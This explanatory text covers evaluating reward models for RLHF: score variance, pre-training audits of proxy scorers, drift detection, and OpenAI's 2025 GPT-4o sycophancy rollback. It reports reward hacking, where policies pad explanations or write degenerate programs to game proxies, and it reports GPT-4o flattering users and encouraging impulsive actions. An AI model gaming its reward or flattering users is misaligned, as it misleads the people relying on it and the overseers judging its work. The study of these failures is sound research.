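A scorer can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor training target. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training also depends on how much the scores vary among the answers that the policy currently writes. Methods such as PPO build on the policy gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the proxy return fastest. For a question $x$, it is

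$$\nabla \hat J = E_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to that question. Each answer pushes the policy in proportion to how far its score lies from the average. If all the scores are close together, the gradient is small whatever their order.

Suppose the drafting model usually writes one of three replies to a question about passwords. One scorer gives them 1, 2 and 3 points. Another gives them 1.98, 2.00 and 2.02, and its scores differ widely only for replies the model almost never writes. Both scorers rank all the pairs correctly and pick the same reply in best-of-n. But with the second scorer, PPO trains mostly on rewards that barely differ, so the model improves more slowly and may gain less in a training run of fixed length.

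Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can produce high variance with one policy and low variance with another, so no ranking of reward models can be right for all policies. This may be one reason the Llama-based scorers failed to train the Tulu policy. Razin and colleagues also found that a proxy with high variance can lead to a better policy than the true reward. The help desk could check for low variance without labels by scoring several drafts for each of a few hundred questions and measuring the spread of the scores.

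Low variance in the scores slows improvement, which is a different failure from over-optimisation. High variance is harmful if the differences between scores reflect length instead of quality, because the policy then learns more quickly to pad its replies. Accuracy measures only how often the scorer is wrong. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly criticises accuracy and related measures for treating every departure from the true reward as harmful, although errors affect training in different ways. For example, if a scorer ranks two terrible drafts in the wrong order, the mistake has little effect once the policy has stopped writing either.

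### Tests designed to predict training

The most direct way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy against it and ask people what they think of the result. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, consider this the gold standard but far too expensive for routine use. They did it once, on a platform where members of the public compare models' answers, to find out which cheaper measurements predict the results. The resulting test, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines human preferences with answers whose correctness a program can check, and covers 12 domains and 12 measures.

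Checking a test against real training runs is clearly better than assuming that it predicts their results, but the prediction may hold only for policies and reward models like those in the original runs. When Malik and colleagues tested their 17 scorers on Preference Proxy Evaluations, the three Llama-based scorers got the highest scores on its correctness questions, as they had on RewardBench 2. Yet these three had produced the worst PPO results of all the scorers except those trained on flipped preferences. Ma and colleagues claim that their test of individual users' preferences predicts both best-of-n and PPO outcomes much better than other tests do, which suggests that it helps to match the test more closely to the intended use.

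Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for test designs that predict how badly a scorer will be over-optimised. They recommend that right and wrong answers differ as little as possible apart from correctness, that tests compare many right and wrong answers of different kinds, and that the answers come from a variety of models. The first recommendation agrees with the style comparisons in RM-Bench, where a scorer could look accurate because correct answers happened to be longer.

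The advice about variety fits some of Wen and colleagues' results. For best-of-n, RewardBench's original answers, which came from many models, predicted outcomes better than answers from any single model (0.75 against 0.64 to 0.70). For PPO, however, answers from the policy's own starting model predicted outcomes slightly better than the mixture did (0.65 against 0.61).

Kim and colleagues warn that test designs that correlated extremely well with the degree of over-optimisation correlated less well with some measures of the policy's final performance. In the extreme case, a scorer that gives every reply the same score can never be over-optimised, because it provides no signal for changing the policy, but it is useless for training. Developers want a policy that improves a lot before it declines, so they need to measure the improvement as well as the decline.

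### A scorer audited before training

In all the language-model studies above, the final verdict came from a learned gold model, public tests or people. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate the true score of every output exactly. The task is based on access rules that allow or block an AI agent's tool calls, such as sending an email, depending on features like the user's role and previous violations. The program can check all 124,416 possible combinations of features. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, receives the rules and a decision, and writes a short explanation of which features caused the decision.

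A set of features is a minimal sufficient reason if it fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and if removing any feature from the set would break this guarantee. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall $R$ is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, taking whichever reason it covers best. Leaving aside penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision, the true reward is

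$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If three features caused the decision and the explanation cites exactly those, the reward is 1. If it cites eight features including those three, precision is 0.375, recall is 1, and the reward is 0.55.

One of the proxies rewards an explanation for citing enough features to determine the decision, but does not penalise irrelevant ones. After 150 steps of training against this proxy, the proxy score on 96 held-out cases was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run the true reward fell to 0.639. Policies trained against the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905. The policy trained against the proxy had learned to cite nearly every feature, with the average number cited rising from about 6 to 7.5 in one run and from 5 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations also became shorter, so monitoring length alone would not have revealed the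 change.

Arunkumar and colleagues audited each proxy before training a policy against it. The audit tests the scorer on texts made for the purpose, so it can be run before there are any new outputs to check. For each of 60 cases, they wrote six explanations from templates, including a correct one, one that left out half the reason, one that cited every feature, and one that cited only irrelevant features. Each explanation had a known true reward. They then calculated two numbers.

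- The selection error is the chance that the proxy prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half an error. It is one minus pairwise accuracy, measured on altered items.
- The signed gap is the signed proxy gap, measured here on the template explanations. A proxy with a positive gap is optimistic, and one with a negative gap is pessimistic.

The table shows these numbers for several proxies, along with the true reward after training. The policy started at 0.731 each time. Where a cell has two values, they come from two runs.

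| Proxy | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps without a training signal, of 150 | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites enough features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall without precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| States the right decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Exact reward with 15% random errors in the cited features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
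| Exact reward with one access rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

Proxies with a low selection error did little harm, even when their scores were far from the true ones. The proxy with a missing rule scored explanations much too low but ranked them nearly correctly, and its policies ended about as good as those trained on the exact reward. The proxy that checks only the decision had the worst selection error but did less damage than the padding-prone one. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight answers in a group usually got the same score, the extreme case of low score variance, and the policy had nothing to learn from.

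Arunkumar and colleagues combined these observations in a formula. Let $e$ be the selection error and $u$ the share of training steps that carry a signal, which a short pilot run can estimate. The true reward lost, compared with training on the exact reward, is approximately

$$\text{damage} = \beta\, e\, u$$

They fitted a β of 1.81 for optimistic proxies and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first run with the padding-prone proxy, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, close to the actual loss of 0.20. For the proxy that checks only the decision, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual loss of 0.16. The close agreement in the first case is not a successful forecast, because the fit uses 13 runs and selection errors from a second audit carried out after them.

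They conclude that optimism is worse than pessimism and that designers should prefer pessimistic proxies. The table supports a narrower claim. The noisy proxy, which had random errors in 15% of the cited features, produced almost the same selection error and final loss as the optimistic, padding-prone proxy. The optimistic proxy looks worse in the formula because its loss built up in about half as many effective steps. A better reason to worry about optimism is that it makes the failure harder to notice. By the end of training, the noisy proxy's scores had averaged about 0.5 in one run and 0.35 in the other, which would worry any developer, while the padding-prone proxy's scores were close to 1.

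### What the audit could not predict

The damage was smaller when Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program in different software and repeated the experiment with two small models. The padding-prone proxy reduced true reward by 0.02 to 0.10 in ten new runs, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. The reduction was larger than two standard errors in seven of the ten. Optimistic proxies again had the higher β, but both β values were less than a third of the originals. The researchers ran preregistered experiments to test several explanations, including the size of the trained component and the numerical precision, but none accounted for the difference.

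The policy's starting skill did matter in one case. Against the same padding-prone proxy, a model called Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.02 after brief preparatory training but 0.09 after longer preparatory training. The proxy's selection error was the same both times, so an audit of the scorer alone could not have predicted the difference. At best, such an audit can identify which scorers are likely to cause trouble, but it cannot determine how many training steps are safe.

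The study is small and its task is artificial. No policy had more than 4 billion parameters, and several proxies in the original experiment had only one run each. Most of the proxies were handwritten rules, so their faults were simple and the researchers knew them in advance. The only language-model judge just had to identify which features an explanation cited, so its good result is little evidence of how well judges that assess overall quality would perform. When the researchers trained on access rules adapted from 14 real, public examples, the task was so easy that 85 of 150 steps carried no signal even with the exact reward, and they could not measure any damage.

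The researchers tested six policies on five of the held-out real rule sets. The policy that had learned to pad got the highest average $F_1$, 0.779 against 0.728 for the untrained model, though the difference is within the margin of error. Its recall was 0.965, but its precision was only 0.702. Even with an exact gold score, this fault became visible only when the researchers reported precision and recall separately.

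A help desk could copy the audit even though it cannot list every possible customer question and no program can calculate the true quality of a reply. For each of 60 questions, it could write a correct, an incomplete, a padded and an irrelevant reply, and have senior engineers confirm the order. The company would then learn before training began that the scorer that adds half a point per hundred words ranks many padded replies above the correct ones.

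## Detecting a change in the inputs, the standard or the scorer

Suppose the help desk's scorer ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly in January but only 64% of a newly labelled batch in June. Nobody retrained the drafting model in between, so the cause is drift rather than over-optimisation. The drift may come from the questions, the standard or the scorer. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these sources, and each needs a different repair.

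### Frozen, fresh and relabelled samples

To find the cause, the company needs a frozen sample from January of, say, 1,000 pairs of replies, stored with the scorer's raw scores and instructions and the staff's labels. In June, the company can take three measurements.

- Rescoring. The company runs the current scorer on the frozen pairs. Changed scores mean a changed scorer. This takes no new labels and could run every night.
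- Fresh labelling. Staff label a random sample of June's pairs, which gives the scorer's present accuracy but no cause.
- Relabelling. Staff judge the frozen pairs again by June's standard. The company mixes them with the fresh pairs so that nobody knows which are old.

The table shows results for three possible histories, all starting from 72%. In the first, questions about networks have grown from a tenth of the post to half. In the second, the company has moved password resets into an app and made similar changes, which reverse the correct verdict on 15% of pairs. In the third, a supplier has updated the judge, turning 10% of all its verdicts from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right.

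| Measurement in June | Different questions | Different standard | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen pairs with a new verdict from the scorer | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Frozen pairs whose correct verdict has changed | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Accuracy on fresh pairs | 64% | 65% | 64% |

Fresh labels would have shown almost the same loss each time. With all three measurements, the company knows whether to collect comparisons about networks, relabel its old training pairs, or go back to the previous judge.

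Neither people nor language-model judges are perfectly consistent, so the company should measure how often their verdicts change on an immediate repeat. In January, it should score the frozen sample twice on the same day with the same judge, and have staff label some pairs twice. If 20% of labels change on an immediate repeat, and the correct verdict then reverses on 15% of pairs, about 29% of labels will change in June. Detecting that rise takes about 350 pairs in each round, by the formula for separate samples. Reading the changed pairs also helps, because ordinary inconsistency affects all subjects, whereas a new standard tends to affect one, such as passwords.

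Several things can change at once, but if the supplier still offers the old judge, the company can isolate the effect of the update by running both versions on the fresh pairs. If the old judge gets 70% right and the new one gets 64%, the update accounts for six points of the loss. Suppliers do withdraw old versions, and then the stored scores are the only record of how the old judge behaved.

A frozen sample can also miss a change in the scorer if it contains none of the kind of text affected. If the January sample had included no Spanish replies, an update that made the judge worse at Spanish would have left every verdict on that sample unchanged. Adding some labelled pairs each month while keeping the old ones reduces this risk.

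### Tests on the inputs alone

Labelling takes time, so many teams first check whether the inputs have changed. Banks have long done this for credit-scoring models, using the population stability index to compare current borrowers with those on whom they built the model. The analyst sorts both groups into the same bins. With $q_j$ for the old share of bin $j$ and $p_j$ for the new share,

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

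Suppose the help desk divides January's replies by length into four bins of 25% each. In June the same bins, from shortest to longest, hold 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%. The index is

$$(-0.10)\ln 0.6 + (-0.05)\ln 0.8 + 0.05\ln 1.2 + 0.10\ln 1.4 = 0.105$$

The four terms are 0.051, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.034. When a bin shrinks, its difference and logarithm are both negative, so its term is positive and cannot cancel the term of a bin that grows.

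By the usual rule, a population stability index below 0.10 needs no action, one from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (*The Population Resemblance Statistic*, 2023) trace these thresholds to an example in a 1994 text by Lewis, who did not derive them from a statistical test. Yurdakul (*Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, 2018) objects that people use them without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

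Those rates depend heavily on sample size. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases in ten equal bins from an unchanged population, the index reached 0.25 in 23.6% of simulations. With 500 cases and a real shift whose true index was 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03%. They count the second result as a failure to detect change, which seems a little harsh because the index settles near its true value in large samples, and Lewis's rule treats 0.1 as a reason to investigate, not to rebuild.

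A test for change should take the sample size into account. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of new cases approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. For four bins, the 5% cut-off is 7.81. If June's shares come from 60 replies (9, 12, 18 and 21), the product is 6.3, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. With the same shares from 600 replies, the product is 63, which is too large to attribute to chance. The calculation treats January's shares as exact, so a small January sample would need a higher cut-off.

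Very large samples make even trivial changes statistically significant, as happened with the GRE essay scores. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose testing whether any bin's share has changed by more than a tolerance set in advance, such as five percentage points.

If the bin for the shortest replies is empty in June, the index as defined in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) is infinite. Potgieter and colleagues write the formula so that an empty bin adds nothing, even though this one held a quarter of the old inputs. Merging small bins before the comparison avoids both results.

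The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative shares of two samples. In the example, the first two bins held 50% of replies in January and 35% in June, so the statistic is 0.15. Unlike the stability index, it depends on the order of the bins. If June's shares had been 15%, 35%, 20% and 30%, the index would still be 0.105, but the largest cumulative gap would be 0.10. The test works best on the raw lengths, where a gap above about 0.056 is significant at the 5% level for 600 new replies and a very large old sample. Potgieter and colleagues warn that with binned data, the cut-off depends on the old shares and is harder to determine.

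Both statistics usually cover one measurement at a time, such as length, which might not change when messages shift from billing questions to router questions. A classifier can compare whole texts. The company labels each message "January" or "June", trains a model to tell them apart, and tests it on messages held out from training. With equal numbers from each month, accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference. Accuracy of 62% on 1,000 test messages is well above the 53% or so that chance could produce. The messages it confidently assigns to June show what is new, though this may be only a new e-mail footer.

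*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared shift detectors on several datasets, altering either the inputs or the mix of correct labels and varying both the size of the change and the fraction of data affected. The best approach passed each input through an already trained classifier and then tested whether the distribution of its outputs had changed. Classifiers trained to tell old data from new were more useful for describing a shift and deciding whether it was harmful. According to the NeurIPS (2019) decision to accept the paper, reviewers mainly criticised the lack of comparison with other kinds of methods, so the result ranks methods only within one family. On this evidence, a help desk that already uses a classifier to sort messages by topic could start by comparing the classifier's outputs from month to month.

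None of these tests can detect a pure change in the standard, such as the move of password resets into the app.

### Reweighting old results to the new mix

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the company can estimate the effect from labels it already has. Suppose another version of its scorer ranks 90% of billing pairs and 60% of network pairs correctly. With 80% billing and 20% network questions, its total accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. With equal shares, it is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75%. In general, with $w'_k$ for the new share of segment $k$ and $a_k$ for the old accuracy on it,

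$$A_{\text{new}} = \sum_k w'_k\, a_k$$

A fresh labelled sample can then test the explanation. An accuracy near 75% would mean that the mix accounts for the loss. If 500 fresh pairs gave 67%, and the old figures came from 800 billing pairs and 200 network pairs, the eight-point shortfall would exceed the margin of error of about five points, so something would also have changed within the segments. Rescoring and relabelling could show whether it was the scorer or the standard.

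Reweighting also makes the total less certain when it gives more weight to a small segment. Here the margin of error rises from 2.1 points to 3.6, because the 200 network pairs now count for half the result.

When no obvious segments exist, the classifier that separates old inputs from new can be used to weight each old message. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an old message probability $p$ of being new, the weight is $p/(1-p)$. A message with $p$ = 0.8 counts as four messages, and one with $p$ = 0.2 counts as a quarter of a message. The weights are only as good as the classifier's probabilities, so checking its accuracy is not enough.

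The method fails where the old and new inputs don't overlap. Suppose a fifth of June's questions concern an app that did not exist in January. The January labels can't be used to estimate the scorer's accuracy on those questions. If its estimated accuracy on the rest is 75%, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Reweighting that ignores the app questions would give a single figure of 75%, without showing that range.

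Thin overlap is almost as bad. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 old pairs involve long replies, and such replies make up 80% of June's. Each of those 20 pairs gets a weight of 40, and each of the others about 0.2. A standard measure of the remaining information, the effective sample size, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which comes to 31. The company would learn more from labelling 50 new pairs than from reweighting the 1,000 old ones.

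### Shifted questions and shifted answers

A reward model receives both a question and an answer, and either can change. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested the two separately in an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They measured the accuracy of an open reward model based on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, on the summarisation comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. They then translated the posts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German. The table gives the accuracy and the calibration error, which here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

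| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy by more than three times as much as translating the posts. This is worrying for policy training, because training changes the answers, while customers mostly change the questions. However, translation may have changed the quality of some summaries, and the study covers only one reward model and one task.

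LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. With moderate damage to the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When the damage was severe, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. Slightly unfamiliar answers may therefore be more dangerous than obvious nonsense, because the scorer makes more mistakes while its confidence remains high. When two summaries are severely garbled, though, it is unclear whether the original preference between them still holds.

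Even random posts lowered accuracy less than expected. A model that can choose between summaries almost as well without the right post is probably judging their general style, so the small drop is not good evidence of robustness. The model may not notice a fluent summary of the wrong post. Similarly, a help-desk scorer that judged style would stay accurate when customers changed their questions, but would fail to notice replies to questions that nobody asked.

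LeVine and colleagues then tried to detect shifted pairs without labels, using only the two scores:

$$E = -\log\big(e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}\big)$$

They expected this "energy" to be low for familiar pairs, which tend to have high scores, and high for unfamiliar ones. A translated pair had higher energy than an English pair 73% of the time when only the summaries were translated, 63% when only the posts were, and 77% when both were. Guessing would give 50%, so the method detects shift but would misclassify many individual pairs.

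Energy is also a poor detector of over-optimisation. A pair of answers with scores of 1.0 and 0.5 has an energy of −1.5. If training raises the scores to 2.9 and 2.5, the energy falls to −3.4, so the pair appears more familiar. Any policy that learns to raise its scores will lower the energy, whether or not its answers have improved.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

The same weighting can also be used to train the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats over-optimisation as covariate shift. When a reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, training produces a compromise that suits the answers in its training data, which came from the starting policy. As the policy is trained, its answers change, and a different compromise would suit them better. Even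 unlimited comparisons from the starting policy would not remove this problem.

Their method retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. For chosen answer $y_w$, rejected answer $y_l$, starting policy $\pi_0$ and current policy $\pi$, the weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

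If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting one to write the chosen answer and half as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison counts 1.5 times. People's preference between the two answers is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of this weight. The method needs no new labels or answers, but it requires the probability of each old answer under the policy that wrote it.

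Ackermann and colleagues train the policy for a stage, retrain the reward model with new weights, and then continue training the policy. They also measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, because the new reward model should be accurate there. On the summarisation task, a one-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% with three stages of the new method, according to a gold reward model and averaged over three runs. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

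It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the weights. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%. Moving the starting point of the KL penalty without retraining the reward model gave 67.5%, about two-thirds of the improvement. The comparison did not include retraining the reward model with equal weights, so the remaining four points could partly come from a new reward model with different errors.

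Extreme weights make the estimate unstable, so Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001, which brings them close to 1. A weight of one million becomes 1.014. Long answers can have far more extreme ratios, but even a weight of 10⁻⁴⁰ becomes 0.91. Their theory describes a full correction for the shift, but their language-model experiments tested only a slight tilt towards the current policy.

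The obstacle is again too little overlap between the old and new policies. The old data will contain no example of an answer that the starting policy writes once in a billion attempts, even though the policies always overlap in theory because a language model gives every possible text some probability. If the help desk's policy has learned a new trick of that kind, giving more weight to old comparisons cannot teach the scorer that the trick is bad, so somebody has to label the new answers.

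### Shift alarms and gaming

A shift alarm sometimes means that the policy is gaming its scorer, as we would expect if over-optimisation is a form of covariate shift. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to write short Python programs, with a simple reward model as the proxy and the programs' own tests as the gold score. When they left the reward model fixed, the proxy score rose from 0.442 to 0.615, while the gold score reached 0.617 and then fell to 0.063. By then the policy was writing degenerate answers of about 17 tokens, compared with about 44 in a healthier run, so a simple test on answer length would probably have raised an alarm.

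In the healthier run, Reddy and Karmakar refitted the reward model every 25 steps, using test results for 10% of the recent programs. The final gold score was 0.397. At each refit they calculated a drift statistic, the average size of the reward model's error on the tested programs. They had predicted a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between this statistic and the hacking gap, their name for the signed proxy gap, but the correlation was 0.06.

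This is weak evidence against drift alarms in general. It comes from one run with 15 refits, and if these were independent, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.5 and 0.5. The statistic also needs test results, so it is not a label-free comparison of old and new inputs. The refits also kept correcting the reward model whose errors the statistic measured. The correlation with the additional gap in the fixed-model run was −0.40, which was not statistically significant but does not support the prediction.

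The two measures can differ because overrating and underrating cancel out in the gap but not in the average size of the error. Suppose a scorer overrates half the answers by 0.3 and underrates the other half by 0.3. The average size of its error is 0.3, but its gap is zero. If it overrates every answer by 0.3, the average size of the error is the same and the gap is 0.3. An alarm for gaming should therefore keep the sign of each error.

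In other experiments by Reddy and Karmakar, the scorer's average error did not track the quality of its selections. In a small program-search task with a fixed scorer, the average error stayed at about 0.10 over ten rounds, while the quality of the best selections fell from 0.154 to 0.125. On real Python programs, refitting the scorer raised the quality of its selections from zero to 0.153 but also increased its average error. They attribute the increase in error to better programs being harder to score.

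Inputs can also shift a long way without any gaming. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems using a 27-billion-parameter judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated the judge on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and kept it fixed during training. The judge's calibration error was 0.074 over 25,600 answers from the changing policy. The average reward it gave stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 training steps, with no sign that the policy had found answers the judge overrated.

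The average length of the policy's answers on a test set rose from 837 to 1,056 tokens, which a comparison of lengths would easily have detected. But accuracy on the same test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, and a policy trained on the correct answers themselves became almost as wordy, averaging 1,049 tokens. The longer answers were a result of learning to solve the problems. A length alarm would have gone off here and also in the help desk's case, where the extra length was the fault.

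When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a policy only on problems that the starting model mostly failed, the judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when 17% of answers were correct. The harder problems explain this better than gaming does, because the judge accepted a steady 9% to 10% of wrong answers throughout training and the answers did not grow longer. In the calibration sample, 36% of answers were correct. If right and wrong answers otherwise looked the same as before, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct in that sample would have only about a 27% chance among the hard problems.

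These results come from one run per reward, only on maths, with a judge from the researchers' own company. The judge was also far larger than the policy, and a stronger policy or a longer run might have exposed the judge's weaknesses.

Whether a shift does harm depends on how the scorer's accuracy differs between the inputs that became more common and those that became rarer. Suppose Spanish questions rise from 10% to 50% of the total, and the scorer is right 72% of the time in both languages. The stability index is 0.88, more than three times the usual threshold for rebuilding a model, but accuracy is still 72%. Now suppose replies that use a trick to win undeserved high scores rise from 2% to 6%. The index on that feature is 0.046, too low to count as a shift under the usual rule, even though three times as many customers now receive such replies. The company also won't have a bin for these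 replies unless it already knows the trick.

Gaming can also occur without any new kind of text, as in Wahi's toy example. Reddy and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 32 programs for each problem, then had the same model judge them without running them. On 13% of the problems where the programs differed in quality, the judge gave 0.8 or more out of 1 to at least one program that scored 0.2 or less on the tests. Nobody had trained or asked the model to deceive the judge. When the judge chose among 32 programs instead of 2, the quality of its selections fell from 83.5% to 72.9% of what perfect selection would have achieved. Every program came from the same policy, so no shift test would have raised an alarm.

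A shift alarm is a reason to label some of the new inputs, but random audits of accepted replies are still needed when there is no alarm. The labels are also the basis for choosing a repair. If a judge has become overconfident because the questions changed, recalibration may be enough. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that 100 labels from a new subject, computer code, cut their judge's calibration error on that subject from 0.142 to 0.090.

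Recalibration that only stretches or shifts the scale leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does not help against gaming and can make the scores more misleading. Reddy and Karmakar recalibrated a judge that underrated programs on average, which reduced its overall error by 30%. But the correction raised scores, so the average gap grew from 0.52 to 0.76 for the programs that the judge had overrated most. To stop its scorer from rewarding a trick, the help desk would have to retrain it on labelled replies that use the trick.

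## Failures for which no segment was built

The help desk cannot label replies that use a trick until somebody has noticed the trick. Planned segments have a similar limitation, because evaluators choose them to catch faults they already expect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to a widely used model. The update had a fault that none of the release tests tracked, and OpenAI later explained how this happened.

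### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals, which cover matters such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

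Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that measured the reactions of a small number of users to the new model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No release test tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's published standard for its models' behaviour, discouraged it.

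OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' doubts. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the fault was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Known facts and suspected causes

OpenAI knows which signal it added, which tests it ran and what its testers told it, but it is much less certain why the update made the model sycophantic. Its early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In some cases memory made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The account reports no experiment that would separate these causes, such as repeating the training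 without the thumbs signal.

The suspected mechanism is plausible, since changes that look safe separately can do harm together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on user approval give them 0.2 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the total weight, the candid reply scores 0.84 and the flattering one 0.66. At 40%, they score 0.68 and 0.72, so training favours flattery. If approval starts with no weight, two changes that each give it 20% would look safe in separate tests but would reverse the ranking together.

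Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the episode partly to ordinary over-optimisation. He thinks OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. He is inferring this, because OpenAI's account does not describe such a model. OpenAI also has not published the measurements needed to establish over-optimisation.

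### An A/B test of user approval

The A/B test used new conversations held out from training, but it lacked a separate standard of judgement. OpenAI judged the results by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward signal was also based on thumbs ratings. If users tend to approve of agreeable replies, that tendency would raise both the reward and the test result.

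Suppose that when users ask about a personal decision, they approve of 70% of candid replies and 80% of flattering ones. An independent adviser would consider 75% of the candid replies sound, but only 50% of the flattering ones. If an update raises the share of flattering replies from 20% to 60%, user approval rises from 72% to 76% while the share of sound advice falls from 70% to 60%. A larger A/B test would only measure the rise in approval more precisely. A segment for personal decisions would also show an improvement if its labels were still based on user approval, even though the advice had got worse.

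Lambert's essay, citing John Schulman, who co-wrote a 2022 paper with Gao, suggests that sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers. A developer could check this by having other people judge some of the same conversations, though they may misunderstand what the user needed.

The testers' doubts were vague, but they deserved extra weight because they did not come from user approval. OpenAI now calls the launch a mistake and says it will block releases over qualitative concerns even when A/B results look good. Lambert notes that models often feel odd and that most measurements looked strong, so deciding whether to launch was harder than it seems in hindsight. A company that wants to act on such doubts should record them for every release to learn how often they precede a real fault.

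### Sycophancy tests since the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and published results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next major model. On fixed conversations resembling real ones, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In an early A/B test, sycophancy was 69% less common in the fast model's replies than in GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less common for paying users. The A/B test measured sycophancy directly, which is a clear improvement on measuring whether users liked the replies.

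However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. The system card does not specify whether the same scorer produced the test results. If it did, the results may be too favourable, because the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that the scorer detects.

OpenAI has also added tests for related behaviour. In May 2025 it listed emotional reliance among research topics that were not yet part of its release process. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published that October, introduced a test set for emotional reliance. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the accompanying update and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted.

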